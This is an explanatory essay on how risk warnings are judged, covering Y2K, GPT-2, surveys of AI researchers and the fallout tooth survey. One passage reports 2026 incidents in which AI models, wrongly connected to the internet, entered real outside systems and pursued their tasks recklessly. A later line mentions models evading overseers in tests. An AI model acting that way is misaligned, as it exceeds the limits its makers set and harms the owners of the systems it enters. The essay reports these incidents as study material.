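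People may not define false alarms the way officials do. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, which is close to the official meaning. But 35 per cent described a warning given without good cause, and 7 per cent thought of a siren test or a faulty siren. Another 2 per cent said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. Someone who sees black clouds and hail but no tornado may feel that the forecaster was right to give a warning, even though officials record it as a false alarm.

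The US National Weather Service did not tell the public when a warning had proved false, or why. Residents had to judge from what they saw and heard, and those who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. Trust may therefore affect how many false alarms people remember, as well as being affected by it.

If people don't keep an accurate count of tornado warnings, which come several times a year, they are unlikely to keep one for warnings about technology. They probably rely on a few famous stories, which can be wrong. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. About a third involved real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. They accepted only four as false alarms: the swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a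 disease of maize.

Their definition helps explain why the number is so low. A case counted only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and strong evidence later showed that it was harmless. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened many parents, but it was excluded because no regulator acted on it. The study is better evidence that people often misremember real dangers as false alarms than that false alarms are rare. The European Environment Agency, which published the study, had earlier considered the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, as another possible false alarm, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

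### The year 2000 problem

Computer memory was extremely expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored years as two digits. They expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, as the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explained in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999). But many programs stayed in use. In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and get 34. A year later, it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Errors like this might cause a pension office to stop a payment or a bank to miscalculate interest. Engineers also worried about chips that tracked the date in power stations and other equipment.

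The programmer Bob Bemer warned about two-digit years in the 1970s, to little effect. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade newspaper *Computerworld*, and executives and politicians gradually took up the subject. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, said he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession (FindLaw, *Year 2000 Report*, 1999). In March 1999 his committee said that talk of the death of civilization was greatly exaggerated but that the problem was "very real" (Baptist Press, *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*, 1999). It also complained that company boards were leaving the matter to their technicians.

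Repairs were estimated to cost about $100 billion in the United States and $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Public concern fell as the work went on. In December 1998, Gallup found that about a third of Americans expected major problems, but a year later fewer than one in ten did. De Jager himself announced in 1999 that the worst was over.

On 1 January 2000 the power stayed on, and most Y2K failures were small. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for returning a film 100 years late. More seriously, the United States lost information from several spy satellites for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Staff took months to discover the error, so a quiet New Year's Day did not prove that every system was working.

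Many commentators then decided that the Y2K warning had been a hoax or a way for computer consultants to make money. Officials disagreed. The Senate committee called its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted* (2000), and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) described the repair effort as a uniquely successful case of countries working together. Both bodies existed to deal with the problem, so they had an interest in this conclusion, just as the consultants had an interest in the original warning.

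The dispute is an example of the prevention paradox, in which a successful precaution can make the original warning look mistaken. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase differently, for a health measure that helps a population a lot but each person very little.) Suppose one country has 1,000 serious computer faults and repairs 980 of them, while another has only 20 and wastes money checking for more. Both would have 20 failures on New Year's Day, so observers could not tell from the number of failures which country had needed the warning.

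### Countries that prepared less

Sceptics answered by pointing to places that had done less. Italy, Russia and South Korea started late or spent far less than the United States and Britain, but had no disasters either. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries did almost nothing and had no serious trouble. The Australian economist John Quiggin used such cases to argue that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

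If ordinary date faults could bring down a modern economy, at least one of the less prepared countries should have suffered badly. None did, which is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts. It also suggests that the last and most cautious repairs, such as replacing equipment that probably had no fault, were poor value.

The small number of Y2K failures in countries that spent little on repairs is weak evidence that the American or British repairs were unnecessary. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, and a small business with a few recent personal computers had little in common with a bank running programs from the 1970s. Countries that started late and spent little also benefited from work that others had already paid for. Once a manufacturer had corrected its software for American customers, it could send the same correction to Italy, and engineers who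 had found no dangerous fault in one type of power station could reassure the owners of similar stations.

According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Bennett told the Senate that some problems abroad never reached the press because many people were "simply embarrassed" about them. That would make less prepared countries look safer than they were, though people could hardly have hidden a failure as large as a national blackout.

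A fairer comparison would match organisations that made repairs with organisations that had similar equipment but did not. The best evidence of what repairs achieved comes from tests before 2000, in which engineers set the clocks of unrepaired systems forward. These tests found real faults, so the problem was not a hoax. The most reasonable conclusion is that repairs prevented many expensive failures, but the predictions of social collapse were wrong and some of the money was wasted.

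### From GPT-2 to the incidents of 2026

Critics of AI companies often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text, but released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. It thought people could use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and described it as an experiment that would give others time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

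Headlines shortened OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 to an AI that was too dangerous to release. Anyone can now download far more powerful models, so people can easily use the story to mock later warnings. But OpenAI had not said that GPT-2 threatened humanity, and people did go on to use better models for spam, phishing and fake articles.

The prevention paradox probably does not justify OpenAI's original decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Two computer science graduates published their own copy in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the model, and no wave of fake news followed. This rough comparison suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, whether or not OpenAI held it back. OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 but a fairly good forecast about its successors, so sceptics and supporters will remember different parts of it.

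More recent events favour the people who gave warnings. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, when a configuration mistake had in fact connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they did. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

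Researchers had warned for years that a capable system might pursue a task beyond the limits its makers intended, and that the makers might fail to contain it. The incidents support both parts of that warning. The warning always allowed for human error, so a sceptic who blames the configuration mistake has not refuted it. The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction, since entering a company's computers is very far from killing everyone. A listener who already suspects hype may even see them as proof of how powerful the products are.

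They may still change more minds than an argument would, because people give a lot of weight to experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes how a warning can lose force with people who have already taken a risk many times without harm. Millions of people use chatbots every day without anything terrible happening to them, which should make warnings about AI less convincing. Yet in the YouGov poll, frequent users of AI were more worried about extinction than people who never used it. Perhaps they had noticed how quickly the technology was improving.

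### Warnings that nobody can score

Mackie compares a warning to fire insurance, which is not a mistake just because the house does not burn down. The comparison works for house fires because insurers can check their prices against thousands of houses, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Calculating a false alarm ratio requires many warnings and a count of how many came true, and nobody would be left to count an extinction warning that did. Anyone who looks at the record will therefore find only extinction warnings that have not come true.

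The passing of time without a predicted disaster is only weak evidence against the warning. Suppose a listener is undecided between a forecaster who gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction within ten years, spread evenly, and a sceptic who gives it no chance. The forecaster's estimate implies that humanity has about a 95 per cent chance of surviving the first five years, and the sceptic's implies 100 per cent. If five years pass without a catastrophe, then by Bayes' rule the listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50 per cent to just under 49 per cent. If the forecaster had said 80 per cent instead of 10, it should fall to 37.5 per cent. Uneventful years therefore discredit a bold forecast more than a cautious one, and they can hardly discredit a forecast that gives no date.

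People who give these warnings could build a record by also predicting smaller events that would happen sooner. Each prediction would need a date, a probability and a clear test, such as whether an AI system will complete a particular task without help by the end of next year. Weather forecasters grade such predictions with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

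Suppose a forecaster gives each of five events an 80 per cent chance, and four of them happen. She scores 0.04 on each of those four and 0.64 on the fifth, an average of 0.16. A sceptic who gave each event a 20 per cent chance would average 0.52. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50 per cent would score 0.25.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later risked his OpenAI shares to speak freely, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts in 2025. Meta announced a program that played at about that level in November 2022, so his forecast was roughly three years too cautious. Anyone can check this prediction, unlike his estimate that AI will probably kill everyone.

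A good record of predictions about board games would not prove that he is right about extinction, because someone can predict AI's capabilities accurately and still be wrong about its effects on people. The most useful predictions would be those on which believers and sceptics disagree, such as how often models will evade their overseers in tests by a given date.

Even these predictions could turn out wrong, because a company that hears the warning may fix the problem first. Before 2000, engineers got around this by setting computer clocks forward to see what an unrepaired system would do. AI companies could similarly test a model with and without a new safeguard, while it is disconnected from the internet, and publish both results.

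## How scientific agreement and admitted uncertainty affect belief

A layperson who cannot check a forecaster's record can still ask how many other experts agree with her. Climate campaigners rely on this when they use consensus messages, which tell people what share of experts agree on a point. The usual message says that 97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that people are changing the climate. A consensus message can raise people's estimates of expert agreement only if those estimates are too low, and on climate change they are. In recent surveys of six European countries, average estimates ranged from 65 per cent in Britain to 71 per cent in Ireland.

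### From agreement to action

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) proposed that learning that scientists agree makes people surer that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and more worried about it. Those changes should then increase support for action. The researchers tested this on 1,104 Americans, who rated their views on scales from 0 to 100 at the start and end of a survey. In between, some saw a message about the scientific consensus, while a control group did not.

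The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points. Each extra point of perceived agreement came with 0.12 points more belief that the climate was changing and 0.15 points more belief that humans were responsible, so the 12.8-point rise corresponds to increases of about 1.5 and 1.9 points. Applying the researchers' estimates for the next steps, from belief to worry and then to support for action, gives about 1.3 points more worry and half a point more support.

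*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found similar results in a much larger test of 10,527 participants, comparing those who saw the 97 per cent message with a control group. The researchers reported each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts *d* into the share of the control group that the average reader of the message would outscore, assuming normally distributed answers. A message with no effect would give 50 per cent.

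| Outcome | Effect (*d*) | Control group outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52–54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | – |

The effect on worry was so small that it could have been zero. A second version of the message added that 88 per cent of surveyed authors from the UN's climate panel consider climate change a crisis, and it worked no better. The participants were volunteers recruited online, and 68 per cent had degrees, so they were not representative of their countries' populations.

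### Whether agreement overcomes loyalty

Kahan doubted that these messages could work on people whose group rejects the science. He reasoned that if people dismiss unwelcome evidence to protect their standing in a group, they should also dismiss the 97 per cent figure, or even harden their views. He also argued that years of publicity about the consensus had barely changed Americans' beliefs about it. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that few people had actually heard the message, while opponents had spread more and more misinformation. In their experiment, Republicans responded more strongly than Democrats, perhaps partly because Democrats' estimates of the consensus were already higher.

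In 2017 Kahan reanalysed the same data and objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group afterwards in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. A half-point effect would be very hard to detect among 1,104 people, so his finding is compatible with a small real effect. Van der Linden's group later repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people and again found support for the model.

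In the 27-country test, right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists changed their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, which counts against the idea that the message backfires. But those estimates mostly show whether people took in the number they had just read. A conservative can accept that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree and still think the scientists are wrong, or doubt that they are real experts, as in Kahan's experiment with book authors. Group loyalty does not seem to stop people learning the figure, though it may still limit what they conclude from it.

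Scientific consensus can also reassure people. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which some participants read that scientists largely agreed about genetically modified food and others read that agreement was low. Beliefs about the food's safety shifted with perceived agreement, as did beliefs about climate change.

### Why AI has no 97 per cent

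The climate figure concerns a yes-or-no question about something already happening, and it comes from specialists in that subject. AI warnings concern a future event, and researchers differ widely on how probable it is. Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on whether it could end civilization, so anyone surveying experts on that risk must first decide who counts as one.

Researchers also define catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, 272 experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and that five still would if people took practical precautions. The examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses,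 so a computer failure that cost banks more than $100 billion but killed nobody would count.

AI researchers agree more about what to do. In a 2024 survey described by Alexander, 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Neither figure would obviously work as a public message about agreement. The experiment on climate change and modified food used 63 per cent as its example of *low* agreement among climate scientists, so a listener might take 72 per cent as a sign of dispute.

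### Two surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that asks researchers to forecast AI's progress and effects, ran the 2024 survey. Over half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2,778 respondents to the group's 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on the wording of the question. The median estimate in that survey was 5 per cent for most wordings.

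In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In the summer of 2024, they asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, and 4.0 per cent fell into a separate category, keeping AI under control and in line with human values.

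| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal | 99,516 authors from an online archive of papers |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Began answering | 15% | 7.6% |
| Reached the end | 14% | 5.3% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| How the danger came up | Researchers asked for its probability | Respondents had to mention it themselves |

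*AI Impacts' FAQ* on its methods compares its own 15 per cent response rate with UCL's 4 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 4 per cent counts only the responses that UCL analysed, while the 15 per cent counts everyone who answered anything. AI Impacts still had a considerably higher response rate on either measure in the table.

A low response rate matters most if people with one opinion are more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing its survey's topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also found that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. These checks cannot remove all bias, but the bias would have to be large to change the overall result. Even if researchers who gave at least 10 per cent were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the half of respondents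 who gave that answer would represent a third of all researchers.

UCL's broader sample included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, which may have lowered the share preoccupied with extinction. The two teams also have different outlooks. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they could see the future. They want policymakers to concentrate on harms the public already worries about.

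### How both results can be right

A researcher might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity this century, and be certain that it is already producing false news. If a survey asks for her single biggest worry, she may well write "misinformation", and that answer is as honest as the 10 per cent she would give if asked for the probability of extinction.

Answers to UCL's question were also spread across many worries. Malicious use, the most common, accounted for only 10.6 per cent, and existential risk came up about a third as often. Karanam, who did most of the coding, answers the title of her commentary, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked each respondent for only one worry, so it did not show that the other 97 per cent were unconcerned about extinction. Karanam adds that the 3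 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

The AI Impacts result is just as easy to overstate. A respondent can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still expect AI to turn out well, and 87 per cent of the UCL respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. The AI Impacts survey also gives no separate figure for extinction. Some respondents mentioned other disasters, and AI Impacts acknowledges that they may have been thinking more of permanent loss of control than of death.

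The probabilities may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by other researchers, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this finding, and that researchers who have thought hard about advanced AI give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who have not. Its figures are good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence of whether the chance is 1, 5 or 15 per cent.

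American voters show a similar gap, since far more of them expect AI to cause extinction than name it as a top issue.

### The one-sentence statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, tried to show agreement without a survey. It published a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

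The sentence gives no probability, date, cause or remedy. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and wants more research could sign it alongside someone who puts it at 80 per cent and wants a ban. This made it easier to recruit famous signatories, but readers had to guess how much the signatories agreed on. The executives' signatures also gave readers reason to suspect self-interest, as they would with a warning from any company.

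A list of signatures shows how many people signed a statement, but not how many saw it and declined. Opponents of climate policy have exploited this weakness with a petition that claims more than 31,000 American signatories with science degrees, a tiny fraction of the people who hold such degrees. The 2023 statement had signatories whose expertise was far more relevant, and it refuted the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, but it could not show what most AI researchers think.

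*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence in a July 2023 YouGov poll. The poll measured agreement, so it does not show whether the signatures had persuaded anyone.

*Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said it helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. This means that people who worry privately can see that their colleagues worry too, and that their colleagues know the worry is shared. A statement can create this knowledge within the industry even if the public never reads it.

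### How news changes the message

Most people learn what experts think from the news. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some hazards that experts consider minor cause an uproar while others they consider serious attract little notice. They compared news of a danger to a signal that passes through stations, such as scientists, reporters, campaigners, officials and friends. Each station selects some parts of the signal and strengthens or weakens them. The public's reaction can then lead to lawsuits, new rules or a fall in sales.

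The results of the 2023 survey of AI researchers were simplified in stages before they reached the public. Researchers gave a wide range of probabilities for extinction or something similarly bad, and the survey team summarized each set of answers with a median. *Scientific American's AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the resulting headlines as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines left out both the range of opinion and the outcomes short of extinction.

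Coxon's resignation shows how a warning can gain strength as others repeat it. His post saying that AI's builders feared it could kill everyone had 24.1 million views within about two days, and employees of other companies added their own warnings. By then *Zeteo's The AI Apocalypse? (2026)* had collected them under a headline about nine experts who thought AI could kill us all "very soon". Readers could mistake these warnings for independent evidence, but the experts worked in the same small industry and were responding to the same post.

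Critics have objected that the framework seems to assume a true level of risk, which society then exaggerates or plays down. Nobody knows the true risk of human extinction from AI, so the framework can help trace how a claim changed between a survey and a headline, but it cannot show whether the public ended up too worried or not worried enough.

Reporters can also distort expert opinion by treating both sides equally when the evidence or expert opinion strongly supports one. Researchers call this false balance. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. In 2004 they reported that about 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it.

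In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various economic questions. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at telling the questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which they were divided. They had seen the correct numbers, so the paired comments must have led them to give those numbers somewhat less weight.

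Interviewing one researcher who fears extinction and one who does not is fairer for AI than for topics on which experts agree, because AI researchers are divided. It can still mislead by leaving out the people in between. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, a view that neither an optimist nor a pessimist would represent.

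### Admitting uncertainty

People who give warnings may fear that they will lose their audience if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 people. Participants read facts about subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global temperatures. Some saw a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others were told in words that the true number might be higher or lower.

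Participants noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and in the source. Most of that reduction came from verbal statements such as "there is some uncertainty." Numerical ranges reduced trust less, perhaps because readers could see how wrong a figure might be instead of having to imagine it.

These ranges described quantities that statisticians had measured. When a report says that researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, the range comes from disagreement among the researchers. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that error ranges and probabilities generally did no harm, while news of disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects, such as lower belief or trust. An AI forecaster who gives her own estimate as 5 to 20 per cent will therefore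 probably lose little trust by doing so, but she may still lose trust if her listeners learn that other experts disagree.

### The Harvard audience

People sometimes hear the whole argument instead of a summary of expert opinion. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

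In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares were able to match the before and after answers of 89 people. The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range (40 to 60 per cent) to the middle of the next. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

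The talk affected newcomers most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend. Newcomers had more to learn, but they were probably also less able to spot weaknesses in the argument.

The study had no control group, and it measured how persuasive one of its own authors was as a speaker. People answered the second survey right after an hour of hearing about extinction, so some may have given the answer that seemed expected, even though the survey was anonymous. Another forty people answered only the first survey. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted a week.

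The largest problem is the self-selected audience, because people who would spend an evening on a book with that title may be unusually worried about AI, unusually open to argument, or both. The study can show that some of them changed their minds, but not how a random group of Americans would react to the same talk. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the 89 people at the event agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction, compared with about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

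## Three warnings that led to action: nuclear fallout, recombinant DNA and CFCs

The Harvard audience had only an argument to judge, but parents in St. Louis who worried about nuclear fallout around 1960 could send their children's teeth to be tested. Governments eventually acted on warnings about fallout, recombinant DNA and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in aerosol cans and refrigerators. The people who gave these warnings suffered different consequences for doing so, faced different suspicions and had different kinds of evidence.

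### The Atomic Energy Commission and its critics

The US Atomic Energy Commission both tested nuclear weapons and told the public whether the tests were safe. In April 1955 its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that fallout from the Nevada tests had "barely added" to natural radiation and attacked "reckless and alarming" predictions, according to *Dangers from Tests* (1955), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Yet a year earlier, an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific had exploded with nearly twice the expected force and showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive debris. Radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) notes that the commission's own studies were raising questions about strontium-90 in food.

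Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that falls to earth in rain. It is chemically similar to calcium, so cows that eat contaminated grass pass it into their milk, and children who drink the milk absorb it into their growing bones and teeth. Strauss's comparison of fallout with natural radiation may have been accurate on average, but it gave parents little information about a substance that collects in children's bones.

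The chemist Linus Pauling became the best-known American critic of the tests. In 1957 he drafted a petition against them with two scientists at Washington University in St. Louis, and 9,235 scientists had signed it by January 1958. Opponents called him a communist or a dupe of communists, although the FBI never found evidence that he had joined the party. According to his biographer Hager in *The Price of Controversy*, Pauling lost research grants, friends, his passport for various periods, and the leadership of his university's chemistry division because of his politics.

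Some of these losses came before Pauling campaigned against fallout, when he was arguing for world government. By 1954 he knew from experience what he could lose by speaking out, so his willingness to issue later warnings was evidence of his sincerity. His science was easier to dispute than his sincerity. Time magazine complained in 1960 that he had predicted more children with serious defects "without qualification" while the question was still open, and that his petition did not mention inspections.

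Hager points out that both sides of the debate used essentially correct figures. Pauling's side spoke of 200,000 miscarriages and infant deaths over the next few generations, while the commission said that fallout was about as dangerous to one person as wearing a watch with a radium dial. The world then had roughly 3 billion people, so even if all 200,000 deaths had occurred in a single generation, the average risk would have been 1 in 15,000. The total sounds horrifying even though the risk to each person sounds trivial.

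### Measuring fallout with baby teeth

Parents could not learn from either figure how much strontium-90 their own children had absorbed. The commission had been measuring it in bones from autopsies, but *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports that the commission did not ask American families for permission and that the public knew little about the programme.

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed using baby teeth instead. Their crowns form around the time of birth and keep the strontium-90 they take up then. Children shed their front teeth at about seven, so a tooth that fell out in 1958 was a record of exposure in about 1951.

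That December, a group of scientists and other residents called the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information began collecting teeth. A federal study had found more strontium-90 in St. Louis milk than in milk from four other cities, though officials said the level was safe. The biologist Barry Commoner, a founder of the committee, had helped draft Pauling's petition, so a critic could reasonably suspect a political motive. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) describe the work as a combination of research and a movement to end the arms race. But the laboratory ran on a federal grant of $197,454, and other scientists could repeat its measurements.

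The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) describes how the survey worked. A family sent in a tooth with a form about the child. Volunteers put the tooth in a numbered envelope, telephoned the family for any missing details, and passed everything to a dentist, who recorded the state of the root and any decay. A single tooth held too little strontium-90 to measure reliably, so the laboratory combined teeth from children born in the same period. It could do this only because thousands of families sent teeth with the details needed to sort them.

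Schools, libraries and drugstores handed out the forms, and each child who gave a tooth received a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". One drive in the spring of 1960 brought in 10,000 teeth in a month, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's public booklet *Baby Tooth Survey*. Some parents wrote to ask what strontium-90 was doing to their children, and one had heard from a doctor that freezing milk would halve its strontium-90. Taking part let families see who was doing the research and gave them a stake in the answer. This may have made the results more believable to them, but nobody seems to have compared them with families who didn't take part.

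Rosenthal, at Washington University's dental school, reported in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that the survey's measurements rose steeply.

| When the children were born | Average strontium-90 in front baby teeth (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
|---|---|
| 1952–54 | About 0.45 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Peak, late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 |

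Rosenthal found that a bottle-fed child's front teeth contained about 0.63 times as much strontium-90, per gram of calcium, as the milk on sale when the teeth formed. Outsiders could therefore check the survey's tooth measurements against milk readings, which came from a different source.

Mangano gives a larger figure, a fifty-fold rise in strontium-90 between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963, partly because the 1950 level was so low. This finding cannot have influenced the test ban of 1963, because children born that year kept their front baby teeth until about 1970. The public had only earlier results in 1963. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published the first of them in November 1961 as *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*. Her analysis drew on a collection of 20,439 teeth. It showed that teeth were a good substitute for bone and that children born in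 1951 had far less strontium-90 than those born in 1954.

The survey measured exposure but did not follow up the children's health. Even after it ended in 1970, Rosenthal called the biological effects of such levels "unknown at present". Burr and Montford cite a later government study that tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 American deaths.

### Why the tests moved underground

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The dates cast doubt on the Appendix's claim that the tooth survey "ultimately persuaded" President John F. Kennedy to sign. He had supported a ban since 1956, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Kennedy (1960), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at Wisconsin Association of Student Councils*, said that there was "no such thing as a minimum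 permissible dose", 19 months before Reiss published anything. Her son recalled that the president once telephoned her about the research, and her husband presented it to the Senate. The survey probably strengthened the case for the treaty but won it few new supporters in Washington.

Years of warnings had not turned most Americans against testing either. In July 1961, Gallup found that the public approved of it by two to one. The United States and the Soviet Union were then in a crisis over Berlin, and people could believe that fallout caused cancer and still fear the Soviet Union more. Both countries soon resumed testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave their leaders a reason to reduce tension.

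In *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) announced the agreement and gave four reasons for it. Fallout was the second, and the others were better relations with the Soviet Union, fewer countries with nuclear weapons and a slower arms race. Burr and Montford's documents show that his administration was especially worried about a Chinese bomb.

The documents also show why the ban was partial. Governments could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but they had trouble telling small underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the Americans wanted. Leaving out underground tests removed that dispute and let weapons designers keep testing. Strauss's successor, John McCone, had proposed this compromise in January 1959. American military chiefs accepted the treaty in 1963 after the White House met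 their conditions on further testing. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell by more than half between early 1964 and 1967, while weapons testing continued underground.

### Scientists who stopped their own experiments

The scientists who warned about recombinant DNA were working on it themselves. In the early 1970s, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in laboratory animals, and colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that used genes from tumour viruses and experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics.

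Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the suspected risk. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American research, issued rules that set four levels of containment, from P1 to P4.

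The moratorium delayed the scientists' research by about seven months in a field where a rival might publish first. They gave up much less than Pauling had, but they had stopped their own work before asking others to.

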